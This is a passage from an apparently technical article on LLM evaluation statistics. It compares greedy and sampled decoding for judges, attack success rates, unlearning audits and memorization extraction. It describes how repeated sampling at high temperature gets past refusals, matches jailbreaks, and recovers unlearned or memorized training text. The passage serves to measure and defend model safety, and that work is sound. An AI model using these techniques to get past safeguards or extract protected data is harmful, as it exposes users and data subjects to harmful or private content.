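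### When the judge reasons before grading

Reading the probabilities is less informative if the judge writes out its reasoning first. Once it has written that an answer contains a serious error, a low grade is almost certain, even if it had only a 50% chance of writing that sentence. The full probability of a grade g is a sum over every line of reasoning r that the judge might write:

P(g) = Σ_r P(r) × P(g given r)

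The grade probabilities that follow a single greedy explanation depend on that explanation. To estimate the overall probability of each grade, the analyst has to sample several explanations and average the grade probabilities that follow them.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grades on RewardBench varied less with reasoning. On a 0-to-1 scale, their average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. When the judges scored answers and the researchers used the mean, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. But the researchers asked only for brief explanations, and the models they tested are now old. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey, reports that longer reasoning has made judges significantly more accurate, so analysts shouldn't drop reasoning without testing.

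Most of the providers in the study by Norman and colleagues did not return token probabilities. Analysts who use these providers' models have to sample repeatedly to estimate the spread of grades. The standard error of a mean of k sampled grades is their standard deviation divided by √k. Item Y's grades have a standard deviation of 1.5, so the standard error is about 0.47 with ten samples and 0.15 with a hundred.

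### What repeated answers reveal about uncertainty

Repeated samples can show an analyst which labels to check by hand. This is simple when the model chooses from a fixed list. If it writes free text, such as the cause of an accident described in a report, the analyst first has to group the answers by meaning, as Zhang and colleagues did in *NoveltyBench*.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use such groups to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. Their method has three steps:

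1. The model answers the same question several times. They used ten samples at temperature 1 in their main experiments.
2. A language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each logically implies the other in the context of the question.
3. The analyst adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups, with the same formula as for tokens.

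When token probabilities aren't available, each group's share of the answers can replace its probability. If seven of ten answers have one meaning and three have another, the semantic entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten express the same meaning in different words, it is zero.

The researchers aim to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. When they asked a model which protein the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one.

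In tests of six models on five sets of questions, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a different answer, the figure was 69.1%.

Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception it learned in training. The result also depends on how the method groups the answers. In one example, it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so it wrongly flagged a correct date as uncertain.

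The researchers assessed the model's accuracy using a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1, which they treated as its best answer. Analysts can similarly use greedy decoding for the label they publish and sampling to decide which labels to review.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used repeated runs to find unstable verdicts. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts, respectively, differed from the majority verdict for the same pair. The medians were only 4% and 6%, so most pairs were stable and a minority were close to evenly split. On average, a majority vote of 11 runs had a 95% probability of matching the majority vote of all 50.

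The same judges also graded each answer separately, and the scores within a pair differed on average by less than half a point on a ten-point scale. Many of the unstable verdicts therefore probably came from pairs of nearly equal quality. In these cases, a single greedy verdict would give a winner without showing how close the comparison was.

At temperature 0, the disagreement rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. However, Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so a judge that favours whichever answer comes first could change its verdict even if decoding were deterministic. Yagubyan also calls minority verdicts "incorrect", but had no human labels for these pairs and so measured only consistency.

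### Why a lower temperature may not reduce the error

Analysts sometimes lower the temperature to make their estimates more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this merely to reduce variance. Miller's argument is about benchmark questions, but it also applies to documents.

Suppose an analyst draws n documents at random from a large collection and wants to estimate what share of the collection the judge would label hostile. The judge gives document i the label "hostile" with probability x_i. If the analyst samples one label per document, the variance of the estimated share is

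(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the probabilities differ between documents. E[σ²] is the variance due to the random draw, x_i(1 − x_i) for document i, averaged over all documents. Averaging K sampled labels per document divides E[σ²] by K, and reading the probabilities directly removes it. Both methods leave x_i unchanged, so the analyst still measures the same quantity.

Temperature 0 also removes the random draws, but it changes each probability x_i to 0 or 1. Miller's example starts with probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The standard errors in the table are for 1,000 documents.

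| Method | Var(x) | Variance from random draws | Total | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, T = 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1.6 |
| Four samples, T = 1 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/8 | 1.1 |
| Reading the probabilities | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 0.9 |
| Greedy decoding | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.6 |

Greedy decoding is no more precise for labeling text than sampling one label per document. Averaging several sampled labels for each document could reduce the random variation, but greedy decoding turns it into variation between documents, which repeated labeling can't reduce.

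This is because any label that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall share of 1s. Greedy decoding can therefore reduce the variance below that of a single sampled label only by changing μ, which is the share the analyst is trying to measure.

Miller's other example shows this happening. The probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3. Greedy decoding labels every document with a probability above one half as hostile, which is three-quarters of them. The total variance falls from 2/9 to 3/16, but the estimate moves from 67% to 75%, and labelling more documents won't move it back. (Whether 67% is closer to the truth depends on how well calibrated the judge is.)

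Miller makes an exception for analysts who want to study the model at the lower temperature. An analyst studying only a fixed set of documents also has no sampling error, because they are not generalising to a larger collection, but greedy labels can still bias the total.

### How labelling choices change research findings

Social scientists use models to label speeches, news articles and social media posts, then test hypotheses with the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. The study used 37 labelling tasks, 18 models and at least five prompts per task, all at temperature 0.

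They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with each model's labels, and checked whether the difference between groups was statistically significant.

GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, the conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 53% for random labels. Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because a tiny change near the significance threshold counts as a different conclusion. But the models also produced wrong conclusions far from the threshold.

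A researcher who tried several models and prompts could find support for almost any claim. In 94.4% of cases where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. This still happened in 69.7% of cases when only the seven best models were used. Each of these results could be repeatable at temperature 0. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their choices in advance and report every combination they try.

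*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024) also found that prompt wording changed both accuracy and how often each label appeared. It tested three models on toxicity, sentiment, attitudes to rumours and the framing of news.

Temperature seems to matter less, at least for average accuracy. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) varied it on seven social science labelling tasks and found no clear relationship with performance. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested Llama and Gemini judges at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and found that their agreement with people hardly changed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how unstable a judge's preferences are. On the harder comparisons, a small Qwen3 model scored 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

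These results suggest that analysts gain little accuracy from temperature 0 and usually lose little. However, two runs can be equally accurate overall and still label many individual documents differently. The experiments compared labels and grades but not conclusions drawn from regressions, so they don't show whether changing the temperature would alter a research finding.

### One fixed label per document

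A published dataset usually needs one value per item. Other researchers can't check the calculations or look for mistakes unless they know which label the analyst used for each document. Fixed labels also let two teams compare statistical methods on the same data.

Saving the labels lets others recalculate the results, whatever the judge's temperature. Norman and colleagues plan to release about 541,000 judgments, including each verdict, the judge's written reasoning and the raw response, so that others can also apply different measures. Saving the labels is also safer than relying on others to run the judge again, because providers sometimes update their models without announcing it.

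Researchers who run a model themselves can also make sampled labels repeatable by setting a seed before each run, as in *Evaluation is all you need* (2024), a guide to labelling with open models.

An analyst can publish the greedy label, the majority label from ten samples, or a mean grade. If the analyst also publishes the grade probabilities or all ten samples, readers can see which labels were borderline and test whether the finding holds without them. This extra data will rarely matter for a clear category such as the language of a document, but it is worth the small amount of storage for hostility or political ideology, where many cases are borderline.

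Neither saved labels nor repeated runs show whether the judge is right, so the analyst also needs human labels for a random sample of documents. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels and no model labels produced false differences about 10% of the time. Adding model labels without a statistical correction raised this to 30–40%. However, small human samples miss many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong overall.

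## Measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests

Safety testers also use model judges to count how often a model helps with requests it should refuse. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of test requests to which the model gave an answer the judge labelled harmful. Testers may send the requests unchanged or alter them with a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals.

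The name suggests a share of attempts, but most studies count requests, and a request may get one attempt or several hundred. At least three quantities go by this name, and they match the greedy score, the mean sampled score and pass@k on a benchmark. Suppose there are n requests, q_i is the probability that one sampled answer to request i is harmful, and g_i is 1 if the greedy answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Then

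greedy rate = (1/n) Σ g_i

one-sample rate = (1/n) Σ q_i

at-least-once rate = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^k]

### One answer against 392

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that changing only the decoding settings made Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, comply with most harmful requests. Their success rate was 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, a well-known jailbreak that alters the request. Tests that used greedy decoding seemed to have missed a serious weakness.

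Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined how the two figures were produced. For the decoding method, Huang and colleagues used 49 combinations of settings and drew eight answers with each, for 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and a separate classifier judged it. In effect, a request counted as a success if any of the 392 answers was harmful. For GCG, the model gave only one answer to each altered request.

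Chouldechova and colleagues liken this comparison to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 98% chance of at least one in 392 draws. Counting a single harmful answer among the 392 as a success could therefore produce a very high score by itself. A fairer comparison would have let GCG succeed with any of 392 altered versions of each request.

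They then reran the decoding experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, plus temperatures of 1.5 and 2. They drew 49 answers per request at every setting, about 250,000 per model, to calculate both the one-sample and the at-least-once rate for each setting.

For the 13B model, the one-sample rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the at-least-once rate over 49 samples rose with temperature and with looser top-k and top-p cut-offs. Most of the apparent effect of the decoding settings therefore came from sampling many varied answers. A second set of 160 requests gave a similar pattern. For Llama 2 7B Chat, however, the one-sample rate rose more clearly with temperature.

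### Why equal averages can hide different risks

The one-sample rate is an average over requests, and the at-least-once rate depends on how the rates for individual requests are spread around that average. All three sets of requests in the table have a one-sample rate of 0.2.

| How often the model complies | One-sample rate | At least once in 49 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Always with a fifth of requests, never with the rest | 0.20 | 0.20 |
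| Always with 15%, one time in ten with 50%, never with 35% | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| One time in five with every request | 0.20 | almost 1 |

Asking again changes nothing in the top row, but in the bottom row a user who keeps asking will almost certainly get a harmful answer to any request.

Raising the temperature in the rerun moved the model from something like the top row towards the bottom one. The model complied less often with many requests, but more requests went from a rate of practically zero to a slightly higher one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average rate, but not in the chance of complying at least once in 49 samples, which rises most steeply when the rate is near zero. Raising one request's rate from 0 to 0.05 increases that chance from 0 to 0.92, while lowering another's from 1 to 0.95 leaves it at almost exactly 1.

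For the same reason, putting the average rate into the formula can overstate the at-least-once rate. The calculation assumes that every request is equally risky, as in the bottom row, so it gives the highest at-least-once rate that the average allows.

Greedy testing can't distinguish the three cases because it gives one answer per request, and a greedy rate of 0.2 is compatible with all of them. In the bottom row, the greedy rate could also be zero, since 80% of the sampled answers to each request are safe and the greedy answers may all be refusals. Sampling one random answer per request doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the rate is about 20% in all three. The tester has to sample each request repeatedly and count the harmful answers to each one separately.

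### What a safe greedy answer can hide

In a proposition, Joshi and colleagues suppose that the greedy answer to a request is safe, but each sampled answer is harmful with a probability of at least ε. Testing only the greedy answer then gives an estimated risk of zero, while the chance of at least one harmful answer in k samples is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 0.01 and k = 16, this lower bound is about 0.15.

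The proposition is correct, but it follows directly from the at-least-once formula and leaves open how many such requests real models have. To count them, Joshi and colleagues sort requests into three groups:

- robustly safe requests, for which the greedy answer and all k samples are safe
- requests with concealed risk, for which the greedy answer is safe but at least one sample is harmful
- deterministic failures, for which the greedy answer is harmful.

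The share of requests with concealed risk is a useful statistic for anyone who can test a model with both greedy decoding and repeated sampling. The paper's table of these shares is not evidence about real models, because its caption describes the results as simulated. The table lists compliance rates for Llama 3.1 8B of 6% under greedy decoding and 32% with eight samples, and it shows a larger part of the risk being concealed in stronger models.

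In all seven rows, the eight-sample rate also equals the greedy rate plus the share of requests with concealed risk, which is suspicious. This can happen only if every request with a harmful greedy answer also produced a harmful answer among its eight samples. A real model might give a harmful greedy answer to a request even when only 5% of its sampled answers are harmful, and eight samples would then all be safe about two-thirds of the time. Greedy testing can therefore overstate a risk as well as hide one.

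Joshi and colleagues also mislabel the curve for one random sample as greedy evaluation in their plot of risk against the number of samples. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of complying with each of 1,000 requests, and all its greedy answers are refusals. Sampling one random answer per request would yield about 20 harmful answers, while greedy decoding would yield none. A tester who can collect only one answer per request and wants to estimate how often the model complies under random sampling should therefore draw that answer at random.

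Measurements on real models suggest that the decision to refuse or comply varies between runs, though mostly on a minority of requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that this decision flipped at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Judging each prompt by a single answer misclassified 7.6% of them.

The paper recommends temperature 0 for safety-critical products because it gives the most stable behaviour. If a product decodes greedily, greedy testing measures the answers its users will see. But at temperature 0 a model can repeat a harmful answer as reliably as a refusal, and rewording the request may change the answer.

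### False alarms accumulate as well

Drawing many samples also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless answers is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.87. A model that never wrote anything harmful would then have an at-least-once rate of about 87%.

An error rate of 2% is realistic. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges with human labels on 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Humans labeled 48 of the answers harmful. The table gives results for four of the judges. The last column applies each judge's error rate to 100 harmless answers, again assuming errors are independent.

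| Judge | Harmful answers missed, of 48 | Harmless answers flagged, of 992 | Share of all answers flagged | Chance of a false alarm in 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 87% |
| Keyword matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 94% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 99% |

The true share of harmful answers was 4.6%, and all four judges' estimates came within two percentage points of it when they judged each answer once. OpenAI Moderation came this close only because its many misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. The same judges could be useless for estimating how often a model gives at least one harmful answer in 100 samples.

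In practice, a judge's errors probably aren't independent, and their effect depends on how they are spread across requests, as it does with harmful answers. If a judge flags every answer to a few harmless requests and none to the others, extra samples add no new false alarms. A tester therefore has to check the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the worst of many answers.

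Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 100 answers to each at temperature 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. A request counted as a success if at least one of its answers did.

| Method of judging | Success with one answer | Success with 100 answers |
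|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B with written scoring rules | 0% | 50% |
| Informal reading by one researcher | not reported | about 42% |

Keyword matching treats an answer as harmful if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals, so it counted as harmful even incoherent text that merely included words from the request. The model judge agreed closely with the manual reading on the requests it counted as successes, but neither is a firm standard, because the reading relied on one person's impression and the researchers hadn't validated the judge.

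Even 42% is well above zero, so repeated sampling did find harmful answers that the single-answer test missed. A low rate per sample could explain the miss. If all 50 requests had the same chance of producing a harmful answer per sample, a chance of only 0.7% would be enough for half of them to produce one within 100 samples. A test with one sampled answer per request would then find no harmful answers 71% of the time.

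False alarms can also change which jailbreak looks most effective. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. In one comparison, a method based on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Precision is likely to be low when harmful answers are rare. If 1% of answers are harmful and a judge flags all of them plus 2% of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of the flagged answers are false alarms.

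*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. This helps, but a strict threshold can miss rare behaviour. With the same judge and 100 samples, requiring five flags would correctly clear a harmless request 95% of the time, but it would also clear a request with a 1% rate of harmful answers about 80% of the time.

A person can often read every flagged answer instead. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of the answers to 50 harmless requests, with 100 answers each, it produces about 100 false alarms. Reading those takes a few hours at most and removes the false alarms without discarding rare harmful answers, although it can't recover any that the judge missed.

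Sampling the judge's verdict adds avoidable noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict all ten times. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the ten verdicts always matched, so requiring all ten didn't change the rate. It therefore makes sense to use greedy decoding for the judge and sample from the model under test.

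Monteuuis and colleagues also raised the tested model's temperature from 0 to 1 and found that success rates moved by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction. They conclude that researchers need not report this temperature. That seems too strong, since 18 points could easily exceed the difference between two models. Some of their evaluations used only ten prompts, so one changed outcome moved the rate by ten points.

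### Which rate to report

For typical use, the relevant figure is the one-sample rate, measured with the product's own decoding settings on requests like those users send. Miller's variance formula implies that, for a fixed total number of answers, sampling one random answer to each of many requests gives the most precise estimate. A tiny rate can still matter in a widely used product. If one in 10,000 answers to harmful requests is harmful, a million such requests will produce about 100 harmful answers.

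The at-least-once rate describes what a persistent user can obtain. It means little without k, the number of tries, because the same model can look safe at k = 1 and unsafe at k = 100. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against k. With 100 saved answers per request, a tester can draw this curve up to k = 100 by using the pass@k estimator and counting harmful answers as hits.

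A persistent user may not need a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and gave each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at temperature 2, without a jailbreak. The at-least-once rate was 0.83. In the earlier comparison, the best jailbreak scored 0.88 and most scored below 0.6. The two sets of figures come from different judges, so they are only roughly comparable.

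The 0.83 may also be too high. Temperature 2 produces more garbled text, and Huang and colleagues had already found and filtered out answers that their classifier flagged as harmful even though they contained only special tokens. Some of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Still, anyone who reports that a jailbreak succeeds within 50 tries should show that it does better than 50 tries with the unaltered request.

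A comparison of two models can use either rate, but which model looks safer may depend on the choice. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 2% chance of complying with any given request.

| Samples per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 12 | 20% | 22% |
| 100 | 20% | 87% |

Model B is safer than model A when people ask once, but less safe when they keep asking. If all of B's greedy answers are refusals, a greedy test will show 20% compliance for A and zero for B, without showing that the order can reverse. A judge with a 2% false-positive rate would produce almost the same figures for a completely safe model as for B, so someone also needs to read the flagged answers.

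The number of answers allowed can also affect how jailbreaks rank. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on the Vicuna 7B model. The first scored 32% with a single answer, and the second scored 64% with up to 25. When the researchers allowed each up to five answers, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. They also changed how the second jailbreak searched for a suitable prompt, so the number of answers explains only part of the reversal.

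Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If α is the true one-sample rate, the judge will on average report

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers it flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers it flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It nevertheless reports 0.60 for one model and 0.46 for the other. This happens if it flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless answers from one model, but 76% and 16% from the other. Testers therefore need human labels for a sample of answers from each model.

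Published results often omit the details readers need to tell which rate was measured. For example, "Top-1" can mean either the share of requests for which at least one attempt works, or the success rate of the single attempt that works on the most requests. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Testers can make reanalysis possible by saving every answer with its request, decoding settings and verdict.

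## Checking whether a model still contains text it should not reproduce

In some tests, the tester knows which text the model should not produce. For example, a company may have promised to remove a person's details from a model, or a novelist may want to know whether a model can recite her book. Testers usually give the model a question or the start of a passage and look for the protected text in the greedy answer. As with harmful requests, a user who samples many answers may still get the text even if the greedy answer doesn't contain it.

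### Unlearning, tested with one answer and with 128

Training a new model without the unwanted data is usually too expensive. Unlearning methods instead train the existing model further, so that it stops producing specified knowledge but keeps its other abilities. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how well these methods hold up under repeated sampling. They used three benchmarks that researchers had mostly run with greedy decoding:

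- TOFU has questions about 200 invented authors. The model has to forget 20 of them, which gives 400 test questions.
- MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news articles, with short answers such as a name or a number.
- WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, of which they used the biology part.

The unlearning methods differ mainly in how they suppress the unwanted text. GradDiff trains the model to give that text a lower probability while preserving performance on other text. NPO penalises the model for giving that text a high probability relative to the original model, and BLUR-NPO changes how NPO balances forgetting against keeping other knowledge. RMU pushes the model's internal representations of the unwanted text in a random direction.

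The researchers sampled 200 answers per question and gave each a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forbidden answer it revealed. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

If every answer either leaks the text or doesn't, the expected highest leakage score among several answers is the probability that at least one of them leaks, which can be estimated with a version of the pass@k estimator. If answers can receive partial scores, the expected highest score can be far above the average. For example, if a model's answers score 0.2 nine times in ten and 1 the rest of the time, the average is 0.28, but the expected highest score among ten answers is 0.72.

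On TOFU, a separate model classified each answer by whether it logically implied the true one. The table gives the estimated share of questions with at least one leaking answer, for Llama 3.2 1B at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
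| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% |
| Control trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |

Leakage rose just as steeply on MUSE-News, where the score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the output. As the number of samples increased from 1 to 128, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.94 for NPO and from 0.12 to 0.79 for BLUR-NPO.

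RMU's score on the WMDP multiple-choice questions rose with k, but this result is harder to interpret because repeated guessing would also raise the score. Free-text answers are better evidence, and RMU leaked more there too as the number of samples grew. NPO's multiple-choice score stayed at 26%, close to guessing, however many answers the researchers drew. When they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, and its free-text answers were often gibberish. NPO therefore passed this test by damaging the model's ability to answer.

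The top-p cut-off mattered more than the temperature. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at temperature 1. A cut-off this low makes decoding greedy at most steps, so a tester who samples with these settings learns little more than they would from a single greedy answer.

### How a suppressed answer comes back

One MUSE-News question asks for the number of the bus route that will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. With greedy decoding, models treated with GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO all failed to give it. The GradDiff model produced a BBC disclaimer and the BLUR-NPO model a prayer. When Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 64 answers from each model at temperature 0.2, the most revealing answer from each model contained 669.

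Their explanation is that unlearning may suppress the start of an answer more than the rest of it. Suppose the first token of a six-token secret has a probability of 0.02, but each later token has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones are in place. Greedy decoding never picks the first token, so it never reaches the others. A sampled answer contains the whole secret with probability 0.02 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.2%, and the chance that at least one of 64 samples contains it is about 53%.

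In one real case, the forbidden answer was £45.50, the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland. After the pound sign, the next correct token, "4", had an average probability of 0.18, and later tokens averaged 0.64 and then 0.86. These averages come from only two leaking answers to one question, and the researchers don't give the same figures for a model that had never seen the article. Such a model might also assign higher probabilities to later tokens in the price, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

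### What a model would guess anyway

The bus-route test also included a control model, retrained without the articles. Its greedy answer was a string of meaningless codes, but 669 still appeared among its 64 samples. The model can't have learned this from the articles, and 669 is an easy guess for the number that replaced 666. The same model also gave the correct figure for job cuts at Vodafone, 11,000, among 128 sampled answers.

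An audit therefore has to compare the leakage with what such a control produces. TOFU's questions are about fictitious authors, so the control in the table could only guess, yet it answered 62.2% of them correctly at least once in 128 tries. (The scoring model may have wrongly marked some of these answers correct, since such errors also accumulate with more samples.) NPO's 74.5% looks much less alarming beside that figure. With one sample, NPO closes 69% of the gap between the original model and the control, and with 128 samples it closes 53%. GradDiff closes only 23% and 19%.

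BLUR-NPO and LoUK leaked less than the control at every k in the table. Lower leakage isn't necessarily better, because a model can also reveal a correct answer by giving it less often than an uninformed guesser would. If a question has only two plausible answers and the model never gives one of them, a user who knows about the unlearning can infer that the missing answer is correct.

The same concern applies to RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' proposed remedy. In each of three rounds, it samples answers from the unlearned model, adds the leaked ones to the material to be forgotten, and trains the model again. On TOFU, this cut leakage to 4.1% with 128 samples, far below the control, without harming answers about the other authors. But RULE trained on the same questions as the final test and used the same scoring model to select leaks, so the result doesn't show how much the model leaks when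 a user words a question differently. On MUSE-News, where training and test questions didn't overlap, leakage with 128 samples was still 0.68.

### Greedy audits get the level wrong more than the order

Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the methods ranked in mostly the same order under greedy decoding as under sampling. The table compares the share of TOFU questions that leaked under greedy decoding with the average for a single sampled answer.

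| Model | Greedy | One sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 30.8% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% |
| SimNPO | 27.5% | 25.2% |
| NPO+ENT | 25.2% | 24.6% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 11.1% |
| Control | 8.3% | 16.8% |

Only BLUR-NPO and the control change places. A developer choosing between GradDiff and NPO would make the same choice either way. The number of samples can still matter when two methods are close. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO with up to 64 samples but more with 128.

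The two columns are also surprisingly similar, given how much leaks with repeated sampling. The researchers broke down the results for one model, whose figures match NPO's. On the 81% of questions where the greedy answer was safe, sampled answers leaked 10.7% of the time. On the other 19%, where the greedy answer leaked, sampling lowered the leak rate from 100% to 62.4%. The averages are similar because the rise and the fall nearly cancel out, much as they did in Chouldechova and colleagues' tests of harmful requests, but many more questions can leak when sampled repeatedly.

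Greedy decoding also causes an error in the opposite direction, making NPO look further from the control, a model that never saw the data. NPO leaks 10.7 points more than the control under greedy decoding, but only 3.7 points more with one sampled answer. The gap is wider under greedy decoding because the control's lucky guesses are rarely its most probable answers.

The audit was repeatable despite its use of sampling. The researchers ran the whole TOFU measurement for one model 25 times with different seeds, and the standard deviation of leak@k was 0.1 percentage points with one sample and 0.7 with 128 samples.

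Even a thorough sampled audit examines only what the model writes. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) used the same three benchmarks and tried to recover the forgotten answers from the model's hidden representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Unlearning had mostly stopped this information from affecting the output instead of erasing it. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned models with retrained ones and found internal differences that were often larger than those between separate retraining runs. Such traces can make the information easier to recover by training the model again. A clean result from 128 samples is therefore reassuring about users who can only send prompts, but much less so about anyone who can download and retrain the model.

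### Greedy extraction and the (n, p) measure

Models also memorise some of their training text without anyone intending it. The standard test is greedy extraction, also called discoverable extraction. The tester splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. The passage counts as extracted if greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly.

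Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this yes-or-no test with a measure that allows for repeated attempts. A passage is (n, p)-extractable if n independent draws reproduce its suffix at least once with probability p or more. If p_z is the probability that a single draw reproduces it, the condition is

1 − (1 − p_z)^n ≥ p, or n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − p_z)

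Solving the at-least-once formula for n gives the number of draws a tester needs. If p_z = 0.01 and the tester wants a 90% chance of at least one copy, n must be at least ln 0.1 / ln 0.99 = 229.1, so the test requires 230 draws. A 50% chance requires 69 draws.

In one example, Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, had a 16.2% chance of reproducing a suffix under top-k sampling with k = 40. Greedy extraction missed the suffix because, after the first 36 tokens matched, the next correct token was only the second most probable, and the greedy text diverged from there. Fourteen draws would have given a 90% chance of producing the exact suffix at least once.

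Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 passages from a collection of Enron employees' emails from Pythia 2.8B. With enough random samples, a user could extract 9.04%, nearly seven times as many. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

Greedy extraction can also overstate how often users see memorized text. If every token in a 50-token suffix is the model's top choice with probability 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, while sampling reproduces it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about one time in 194. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling took about 17 draws per passage to match the greedy extraction rate when a passage counted as extracted if it had at least an even chance of appearing in one of the draws. When the required chance was 99.9%, sampling took about 169 draws. A service that samples its answers and limits each user to a few attempts may therefore leak less than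 its greedy extraction rate suggests.

The ranking of models could also change, unlike in the TOFU results. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is similar in size and was trained on the same data. But for any given n and p, more passages were extractable from GPT-Neo.

Hayes and colleagues suggest choosing n and p according to the kind of text, since neither has a single correct value. A developer might tolerate a stock phrase that appears after ten draws, but not a credit card number that appears after ten thousand, because a thief can check each candidate number elsewhere.

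### Scoring a known text without sampling

Finding p_z by sampling would be expensive, because a probability of 0.001 shows up only once in a thousand draws on average. But an auditor who already has the suffix can calculate its probability directly:

1. The auditor feeds the model the prefix and the suffix together.
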